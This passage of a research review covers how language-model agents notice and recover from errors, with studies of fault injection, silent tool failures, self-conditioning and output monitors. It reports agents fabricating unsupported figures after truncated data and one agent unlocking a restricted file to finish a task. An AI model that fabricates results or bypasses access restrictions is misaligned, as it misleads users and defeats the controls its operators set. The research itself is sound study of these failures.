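Keeping a failed call on record can also make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), cited by Woo and colleagues, reports that the record raises the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54 in small models. The six models tested had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. These are very small by current standards, and the smallest has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B.

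Gumaan made each faulty call by altering a correct one, for example by leaving out a required argument, so the models did not choose these calls themselves. Gumaan then measured the probability of four candidates for the next call: the faulty call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The figures of 0.06 and 0.54 are the faulty call's average share of the total probability of those four, before and after the failure was recorded, not the chance that an agent would repeat the call in practice. When the model always took the most probable token, it reproduced the faulty call exactly in none of the cases before the failure and in 19% after it. The rate after the failure ranged from 43% in the smallest model to zero in two of the others.

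The usual explanation is that small models do not understand error messages. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, for instance, report that smaller models often fall into repeated invalid calls because they fail to interpret the feedback. Gumaan tested this by pairing the same faulty call with different replies from the tool. One reply was the real error message, and another was a neutral acknowledgement that said nothing about success or failure. The rise in the logarithm of the call's probability then splits into two parts:

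total rise = rise with the neutral reply + further change when the error message replaces it

The neutral reply alone accounted for 83% of the rise in repetition. Language models tend to copy text from their context, which is why they repeated the call. With tool calls, the error message made repetition slightly more likely still. In a second set of tests, on repairing programs, it made repetition slightly less likely, but the effect was far too weak to cancel the copying.

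Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Simply stating that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text of the call. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call barely changed the probability.

Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 tasks. Normally, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. Deleting each failure from the record raised this to 80%, because the model always took the most probable token and was back in the context that had produced the mistake. Blocking the exact text of earlier failed calls cut the rate to 8%, but the model got no better at finding another way and still completed 42% of the tasks, the same as before.

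Gumaan found that larger models in the same family copied less, but the trend is too uncertain to show where the effect might disappear. Woo and colleagues' larger models mostly had the opposite problem with ordinary tool results, failing to repeat calls worth repeating. The 0.54 figure therefore should not be taken as a general fact about language-model agents.

### Whether the ability is missing or blocked

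On one reading of these experiments, the models are not responding to the error. A model that rejects "5 × 16 = 96" in a memory block but overlooks it in its own reasoning seems to be responding to how the error is presented. Similarly, a driver who steered back into the lane only when a passenger mentioned the drift would be depending on the passenger. Gumaan's results support this reading best, because the content of the error message made so little difference. It is also hard to explain why Llama 3.3 70B switched between stopping and calling again if the refusal of access determined its response.

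Alternatively, the models may be able to recognise the error, but something about its presentation prevents them from using that ability. Neither the word "Wait" nor a change to their internal activity could have given Tsui's models any knowledge of arithmetic. Five of Woo and colleagues' models gave three different and fitting responses when the error was presented in a note, without any advice. The evidence favours this explanation for models of this size and larger.

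Some sensitivity to labels is also reasonable. A tool result may contain text written by a stranger, and a model should not give that text the authority of a user's request. Woo and colleagues warn that copying a tool's error message into a user message could let a malicious tool exploit that authority. But this does not justify the failures described here, because five times sixteen is 80 no matter who gives a different answer, and the tools in Woo and colleagues' controlled studies were safe to call again.

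Whether these models have control that they fail to exercise depends on which circumstances count, because control in Shepherd's sense is relative to a set of circumstances. Missing in the dark doesn't show that a darts player lacks skill, since we normally assume that the lights are on. For a tool-using agent, the normal conditions are that tool errors arrive as tool results and its own mistakes remain in its own text. In those conditions, Qwen3 8B repeated none of the calls that had failed with transient errors. It could tell that a repeat was needed, but it had very little control over this kind of recovery until someone else rearranged the conversation.

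The researchers also did part of the error detection themselves. Chen and colleagues knew which claim was wrong because they had planted it, and they copied only that claim. Tsui added "Wait" to replies that already contained an error. An agent would have to decide for itself when to doubt its work, and Huang and colleagues' results show that indiscriminate doubt can lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones.

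The most capable models tested by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier, and Woo and colleagues tested newer models only at modest sizes. The gaps are much smaller in most reasoning models, which suggests that training can remove a good deal of this dependence on labels. We don't know whether it has done so in the strongest agents of late 2026. A fair test would use mistakes that those agents make themselves.

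## What agents do when their tools fail

Researchers can also make one of the model's tools fail without changing the model's text. Engineers call this fault injection and have long used it to test computer hardware and online services. Software placed between the model and its tools passes most calls through unchanged, but responds to a particular call with an error message or an altered result. The model then has to choose its next step, as it would if the tool had failed on its own.

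When researchers inject a fault, they know what went wrong and at which step, and they often know which responses could still have completed the task. People rarely have this information about failures in ordinary use. Researchers can also run the same task with working tools to see how often the agent would have failed anyway. Fault injection therefore provides the kind of disturbance that Frankfurt's account requires.

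### Tasks with every route mapped

Zhu and colleagues built the 400 tasks in ToolMaze from 270 simulated tools. For each task, they drew a map of the tool calls that could complete it and listed every valid route. A language model then turned the map into a user's request. A quarter of the tasks have a single route. The others have a substitute for one step, an alternative route of several steps, or several such choices.

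Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four faults, which are either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call to the tool, while a permanent one affects every call. If the map offers several tools for a step, the fault strikes whichever one the agent calls first, so no agent can avoid it by a lucky choice. The main measure is:

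recovery rate = (runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered) ÷ (runs in which the agent met the fault)

An agent recovers if it retries after a transient fault, takes another valid route after a permanent one, or stops when no route is left.

Zhu and colleagues meant the silent faults to be noticeable. They had a language model write the false results and told it to make each one detectable with common sense or basic logic. For example, a weather tool might report −50°C in a city, or a search might report ten items but list two.

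Even so, the agents did much worse with silent faults. On average, agents that had been warned about tool failures recovered from 81% of explicit transient faults but only 28% of silent transient ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%. The gap is smaller for permanent faults mainly because the agents already handled explicit ones badly. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the nine models completed, first with a standard prompt and then with the warning. If a task can no longer be done, stopping and reporting the failure counts as completing it.

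| Model | Working tools, standard prompt | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 → 66 | 33 → 37 | 8 → 15 | 9 → 17 |
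| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |

GPT-5.5's average across the four faults rose from 31% to 44%. All these models were available by June 2026, and the leading laboratories have since released stronger ones.

According to the warning, tools may fail or return unexpected data, so the agent should consider whether the values in a result are reasonable, and should stop and report if no tool can do a required step. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed six times as many tasks with silent transient faults with this warning as without it. The warning contains no facts about city temperatures or item counts, so Gemini must already have been able to recognise many of the false results. It usually did not use that ability without the warning, much as Tsui's models corrected their own mistakes only after the word "Wait". Part of the gain may also come from the advice on what to do next.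 Even with the warning, Gemini failed more than half of these tasks, although a second call to the same tool would have returned correct data.

An agent can detect a fault and still respond wrongly. In one ToolMaze run, a model identified a tool's data as permanently corrupt but still called the next tool in the sequence.

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. For each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the share of tasks completed with working tools rose by 17.85 percentage points, 3.66 times as much as the recovery rate, which rose by 4.88 points. Because there were only six models, from several developers, differences in training could account for much of this ratio. The comparison suggests that size alone does little for recovery, but it doesn't show what a larger model could learn from training aimed at recovery.

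### Noticing a fault and acting on it

The recovery rate combines noticing a fault with responding to it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, scored the two separately. The experiment consisted of 1,920 runs on 24 tasks involving simulated file systems, travel bookings, share trading and similar services. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, each in an ordinary and a reasoning version.

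Some runs had an explicit fault (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed argument). Others had a silent one, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item removed. Another model read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This second model was not told whether the run contained a fault.

Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit fault and 58.8% of runs with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections of silent faults may reflect general caution. The rates for the three explicit faults were within one percentage point of one another, even though agents need to retry after a timeout, make a new plan when a tool is missing, and correct the call when an argument has been renamed. Detection seems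 to have depended on whether there was an error message and hardly at all on which fault the message described.

A missed silent fault counts less against an agent here than in ToolMaze, because some of the altered results probably contained nothing that would have alerted a careful person. An agent can tell that something is wrong if the fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity, but a share price that is 20% too high may look normal.

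The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. These differences had no measurable effect on recovery. The judge relied only on what the agent wrote, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as missing it. Still, a change of action is not a reliable sign that an agent has noticed a fault. Unlike the very small models in Gumaan's experiments, these models rarely repeated a call blindly. After a fault, they made the same call with the same arguments three or more times in a row in less than 2% of runs.

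Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the files, bookings and balances at the end of a run with those from a run of the same model without faults. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so this is the proper baseline. A missing tool lowered the match rate to 39.9%. Silent corruption left it at 60.4%, within the normal variation between runs. But this measure misses an important kind of harm, because an agent can read a false balance and report it to the user while leaving every file and booking correct.

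Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, found a similar gap between finishing a task and understanding what went wrong. They gave models partly completed plans that contained errors, and asked for a diagnosis and a revised plan. On the simpler tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 94.8% but scored 78.9 out of 100 for diagnosis and 55.2 for replanning. GPT-5.2 completed 92.6% and scored 81.8 for diagnosis and 41.2 for replanning. Guan and colleagues analysed two models by error type, and both had the most trouble diagnosing redundant tool calls, which cause no error. A language model did most of the scoring and gave the same mark as a human about 81% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

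### How half a table became a false total

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents tell the user after a tool fails. In their test environment, RetryRealistic, agents work with real files, databases and a local web server. Four agents attempted 30 tasks with nine types of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one. It marked an answer as fabricated if the agent asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

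| Agent | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |

The Llama models date from 2024, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, and DeepSeek-V4 from 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that the share of correct answers alone does not show.

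The type of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. When the tool refused permission, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. When it returned truncated data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. The true effect of truncation is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, there was nothing to cut.

In one of these runs, the agent requested a sales table whose revenue added up to $48,750, and the tool returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent correctly added up those rows and reported the result, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows". Every number it used came from the tool. Its mistake was to claim that the total covered all the rows without checking how many there were. RetryRealistic's agents have tools that can count the lines in a file or the rows in a database, so one more call might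 have shown that rows were missing.

When a fault cannot be cleared by retrying, agents seem to fabricate more often after few retries than after many. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they fabricated out of something like desperation.

| Retries of the same visibly failing call | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 45.1 | 20.7 | 34.3 |
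| Two | 19.0 | 11.9 | 69.0 |
| Three or more | 10.9 | 7.0 | 82.2 |

Retrying probably did not make these agents more honest. The table counts only retries of calls that returned an error, and a truncated result looks like a success. Runs with truncated results, the fault that caused the most fabrication, are therefore counted in the top row. An agent that retried three times had received an explicit error each time, with no figure in it to report. When a tool refused access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs regardless of how often they retried.

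Agents seldom questioned data that arrived without an error message. In 554 of 609 runs with truncated or malformed data, they repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them.

To test this explanation, Kaynar and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they kept the faulty call the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when the reply was partial data, 19.8% when it was a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it was a message that the data were unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the message. The message made little difference to Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with the message.

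### Retrying, switching and stopping

An agent that retries everything looks skilful if a random fault disappears on the next call, while an agent that makes one sensible retry looks incompetent if the fault persists. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by fixing in advance which routes can still work. In some runs, the original tool remains usable, so retrying can succeed. In others, they block one tool for the whole run but leave an equivalent one available. In a third group, they block every route, so the agent should stop and pass the problem to someone else. They also add random faults to about 40% of the remaining calls, up to five in a run.

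One study tested seven open models, from Qwen3 4B to GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, on ten sets of tasks. Tool faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. On one set of shop-service tasks, Qwen3 4B fell from 71.9% to 25.2%, while MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 71.0% to 61.3%. Larger models often, but not always, lost less.

In Bench2Robust, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used runs with no remaining route only for training, because the underlying tests give no credit for stopping correctly. ToolMaze does give credit for it. In its 100 single-route tasks, a permanent error leaves the agent nothing to do except stop and report. With the standard prompt and an explicit error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled only 6 of these tasks correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 9. With the warning, the figures rose to 21 and 60. Some of the original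 failures may have resulted from following instructions too closely, since the standard prompt requires the agent to complete every part of the task and only the warning includes instructions on when to stop.

Tests can also reward an agent for continuing when it should stop. In RetryRealistic's main experiment, agents could not change the permissions on a file they couldn't read. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from zero to 4.2%. DeepSeek-V4 was evidently good at finding another way to reach its goal. But if somebody had locked the file on purpose, unlocking it would bypass an access restriction, much like using a colleague's password to get data.

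### Monitors that check the results

Several teams have tried to add the checks that agents skip. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. After an error appears, the model reviews each step and may, for example, advise the agent to stop repeating a call that won't work. When the agent submits its final answer, the code checks whether the answer's main figures appear in any tool result. It also recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer fails these checks, the agent gets one chance to revise it.

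The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, so checking figures in code was the better method.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, it never acted because it acts only after an error and none occurred. The code also cannot catch a false total like the one for the sales table, because recalculating it from the rows the agent received gives the same $32,000.

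*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that checks each tool result as it arrives. The software first looks for rules that hold in every run where the tools work. For example, a price may always be above zero, or a weather report may always name the city in the request. When a later result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result unchanged and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that could help, including the one that just failed. The agent is free to ignore the note.

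Two DeepSeek-V4 models and two Qwen 3.7 models each attempted 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. The notes raised the number of completed tasks from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%). The agents were already prompted to inspect unexpected results, and the notes helped about as much when the DeepSeek models were allowed more reasoning. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 to 20 out of 80.

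The list of tools seems to have produced most of this gain. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list and kept the warning, the agents did no better than with no note. Restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Naming the broken rule instead of giving a general caution made no measurable difference, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 18 points. On complicated tasks, agents may therefore overlook a silent failure, and may also fail to find a substitute after being warned about it.

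The monitor can detect only the kinds of fault that its rules describe. Someone who had not seen the rules designed a set of faults modelled on real incidents, and the monitor caught about 46% of them. It flagged 25 of 30 faults in structured values, such as numbers and dates, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. The notes also carry a small risk when nothing is wrong. In 114 pairs of runs with working tools, agents completed 74 tasks both with and without the monitor, but five succeeded only with it and five only without it. Whether a correction prompted by a monitor counts as the agent's own is a further question.

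### Remembering failures and training on them

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave the agent a structured memory of failures instead of a way to check results. The memory holds a list of equivalent tools and rules for when to retry, verify or give up. It also holds an estimate of how often runs have recovered from each type of error with each tool. After every task, the harness updates these estimates based on whether the agent succeeded.

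The test of the memory used Qwen3 4B on 402 shop-service tasks kept out of training. With faults and no extra tools, the memory raised the success rate from 20.1% to 36.9%. Reinforcement learning on faulty tools raised it to 26.4% without the memory and to 40.8% with it. Performance with working tools stayed at about 64%. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning hardly helped, so practice at the task does not seem to teach recovery.

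Most of the memory's benefit came from its fixed content, the list of tools and the rules. In another test with 1,339 tasks, this content raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, while estimates from earlier failures, used alone, raised it only to 24.9%. As in Panthi and Abdelfattah's study, the agent improved mainly because someone had told it what else it could try.

The effect also varied with the type of fault. The memory raised success from 12.4% to 32.5% in runs with a timeout, but success fell from 33.8% to 29.2% in runs where a tool returned a false fact. Advice on how to respond to a fault is of little use to an agent that hasn't noticed one. Adding training to the memory raised success in the false-fact runs to 39.8%, so training seems to have helped more here. That figure comes from a single training run of a small model, so the result needs to be replicated.

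*PALADIN* (2025) describes another kind of training, in which a model learns from records of tool failures followed by successful recoveries. The system also retrieves similar examples while the agent works. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. One comparison agent, trained only on successful runs, did well when tools worked but could not recover when they failed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' Fission-GRPO also trains models to recover from execution errors.

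These results suggest that poor recovery is not a fixed limit of language models. But PALADIN's main figure concerns execution errors, which give a visible sign that something failed. An agent could learn to respond very well to such errors and still mistake half of a sales table for the whole table.

### Failures outside fault-injection tests

Injected faults are much more frequent than most real ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran a fault detector on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.8% of them. Some of the flagged responses were marked as successful but contained error messages. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the detector misses many faults and raises some false alarms. When Chen, Nguyen and colleagues cut the share of calls with injected faults from 40% to 5%, Qwen3 4B's success rate rose from 21.6% to 53.2%, which is still about 11 percentage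 points below its rate with no faults.

Silent failures also happen in systems in everyday use. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a 2026 study by Wu of one such system, in which an agent mistook a saved copy of a web error page for genuine content and wrote a confident analysis based on it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the system's silent failures. We cannot estimate how common such failures are from one system, but the incident closely resembles what Kaynar and colleagues produced on purpose.

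None of the fault-injection studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The low scores of earlier models are a poor guide to how often these newer ones overlook silent failures, because performance changed so much with a warning or training.

### Why unannounced errors are harder

An explicit error replaces the result the agent requested. If the refunds tool returns a refusal, the agent has no refund figure to subtract, so it can't continue as planned. After a silent failure, the agent still has a figure and can carry on. To notice the fault, it has to compare that figure with some expectation of its own.

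That expectation can have different sources. Common sense is enough to reject a stock count of minus four. To notice that a list has lost an item, the agent has to compare it with the longer version earlier in its context. To notice that a tool has returned only half of a sales table, the agent may need to make another tool call.

This helps explain why similar instructions had different effects. ToolMaze warned agents to look for unreasonable values, and its silent faults were obviously unreasonable. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, but many of the altered values were plausible, and detection of silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication after refused permission fell from 15% to 6%, but with truncated data it went from 38% to 40%. The agent with the sales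 table had obtained all its numbers from a tool, so this instruction gave it no reason to stop.

Written reasoning seems to help agents notice problems. When Kaynar and colleagues had the agents act without first reasoning in writing, the share of correct answers did not change, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With truncated data, it rose from 38% to 52%. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed less, but that study compared different versions of a model, all prompted to work step by step, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

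The implausible results in ToolMaze are the strongest evidence against control. The agents had everything they needed to detect the fault, and several did much better when told to look, so they had an ability that they rarely used in normal conditions. Truncated data are weaker evidence, because people also rely on figures that look complete. Kraishan points out that research on automation has found that human operators accept wrong output when nothing in its presentation suggests a problem.

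An agent can't check everything, so a competent one has to choose when to check. Half the rows of a sales table are enough if the shop manager only wants to know which columns it contains, but the agent should count the rows first if the manager wants the annual total for a tax return. Giving an agent the same truncated table with each of these requests would test whether its checking depends on its goal. These studies varied the fault, the prompt and the model, but none ran that comparison.

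## How errors build up step by step in long tasks

An agent that overlooks a faulty result will usually go on to use it, so an early mistake can spoil a great deal of later work. The simplest estimate of this danger treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

probability that all *n* steps succeed = *p*ⁿ

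An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue against language models at a New York University debate in March 2023. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes each token based on the text before it. LeCun treated each token as a step and argued that a long enough answer is almost certain to go wrong somewhere, however small the error rate.

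Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions but draw a more hopeful lesson. The formula can be solved for the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

*n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

When *s* is 50%, an agent that is 99% reliable per step can complete tasks of 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete tasks of 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long, so tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is.

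### Adding recovery

LeCun's objection assumes that nothing repairs an error once it has happened. Suppose instead that the agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do harm. Then:

probability of success = [1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)]ⁿ

If *p* is 0.99 and the agent repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and the 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

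Agents have usually recovered from fewer than nine in ten errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. In one run, an agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that to resume the search. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks, typically within two or three steps. With *p* still at 0.99, those rates would give success on 64% and 51% of 100-step tasks.

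These figures are only illustrations, because the formula treats every unrepaired error as fatal and every repaired one as harmless, which is not true of real runs. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 20.6% of the runs in which they recovered from none of their errors, so some errors did not matter. They completed only 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from all of their errors, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, which is no better than with no recovery.

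The formula also uses a single recovery rate, but on the desktop tasks the rate varied by model and by kind of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

An agent's errors are not independent, because it often goes wrong again for the same reason. Gumaan cites a statistical model of repeated attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to fix. Assuming independence overestimated the chance of at least one success in three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

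The remaining assumption is that *p* stays the same throughout a task. Real tasks are a poor test of this because their later steps may be harder.

### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task whose steps are all equally hard. It was meant to test execution, or carrying out a plan, separately from planning and knowing the relevant facts. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the user gave the model one word, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and state the new total. The model only had to execute, because the user's words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge.

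Suppose "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31. The correct running totals are 88 and 57. A model that answers 90 and then 59 has made one error, because it correctly subtracted 31 from its own mistaken total. Sinha and colleagues scored the accuracy of each turn this way, so a wrong total did not automatically make every later turn wrong.

The study tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to give the running total immediately each turn, with no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. Models remained almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers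 or only had to add two numbers. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so *p* was not constant. The cause might have been the growing length of the context or the mistakes accumulating in it.

### Planting errors in the history

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, the models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context already contains errors that appear to be its own.

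Larger models stayed accurate for longer. With an error-free history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. They still became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way. After many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

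Later work found that confidence gives limited protection against earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared how reliably Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved spatial puzzles with and without earlier errors in the conversation. It reports a correlation of 0.74 between the two when the user had made one error, but only 0.52 when the model's own turns contained two. The model therefore became less reliable on some problems it normally solved with confidence.

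Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies. Asking Gemma 3 models to recheck the total at every turn helped at first, but the checking used up their context sooner. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context worked better. This suits a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but few real tasks are like this.

Turning on Qwen3's thinking mode removed the effect. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also helped models carry out more steps within a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six without written reasoning.

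### Signs of the same effect in agents

Keeping a running total is very different from an agent's ordinary work, so Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general-purpose assistants), 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

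Sinha and colleagues warn that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective, so they built an artificial task. The percentages also cover only failures, not all runs. An agent that goes in circles may be copying its past errors or may just have no better idea, and we can't tell which from a log. The planted errors are much stronger evidence because the researchers changed the history and kept the task the same.

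### How long runs go wrong

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that the evidence does not support the assumption that errors occur independently at a steady rate, though it treats this as a useful starting point. Under that assumption, longer tasks would simply fail more often. One of the survey's examples is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses had no clear connection with the context filling up.

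Coding agents can also destroy their own correct work. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models. In two of the three harnesses, 60 to 69% of the five stronger models' failures came after the agent had found and edited the right parts of the program. Among 914 such failures from one harness, 29.1% were cases where the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in its final answer. In another 10.6%, the agent wrote something close to the reference solution and later overwrote or damaged it.

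Five agents wrote exactly the reference solution and then broke it with later edits. All five intermediate versions passed the full set of tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them, so the agents could solve the problem. This is a clear case of what Shea means by a lack of coherence. "Close to the reference" is a looser category based on overlapping text, and about two thirds of those 97 cases matched the reference only partly.

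Repeated, abandoned edits made up a larger share of failures in longer runs, but damage to nearly correct work did not. If every extra step carried the same risk of ruining a good solution, we would expect that damage to become more common in longer runs too.

Some agents notice a problem and carry on regardless. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) describes an agent that had to work out which variables in a data set influence which others. It was told that nothing influences a variable called U, but its analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the instructions, then reversed the arrows without checking what had gone wrong in the analysis, and the run failed.

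Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen model. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the other 28. The pattern usually appeared late, about 84% of the way through a failing run, so it may often be a symptom of a run that was already beyond recovery. With a second model, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Counting words such as "but" and "wait" predicted failure about as well, although it often picked out runs that were merely wordy. Still, the agent in the example clearly detected a deviation without correcting it.

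### Errors in the record and errors in the world

Removing old turns reduced self-conditioning in the running-total task, but that task has no external state for a mistake to damage. When an agent has saved a wrong value or overwritten a file, a harness that deletes the mistake from the agent's context leaves the damage in place and removes the evidence of it.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with puzzles in which an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals. They stopped runs at 319 points where the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, with different versions of the history but the same saved values. With the original history, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. When the history falsely showed that the agent had saved the correct value,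 the figure fell to 44%. A truthful note describing the mistake and giving the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length without this information.

The model did worse with the false history, even though that history contained the right answer and copying from it should have helped. Perhaps the model treated the entry as finished and did not return to it. The benefit of the truthful note is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks, because a note containing only the correct value produced most of the gain, and a warning that identified the wrong entry without correcting it had no clear effect.

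A harness can avoid the conflict by restoring the record and the world together. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working files before each of the model's decisions. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness restores the context and files from that point, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

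In one task, an agent had to repair a program and catalogue a set of image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that had to stay unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini ran the cataloguing tool in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate the originals but couldn't. An agent that started again from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and failed in 26 further attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept its repairs, chose the correct mode and finished the task.

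Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 engineering assignments. After each submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4, including versions with one part of AgentRewind removed.

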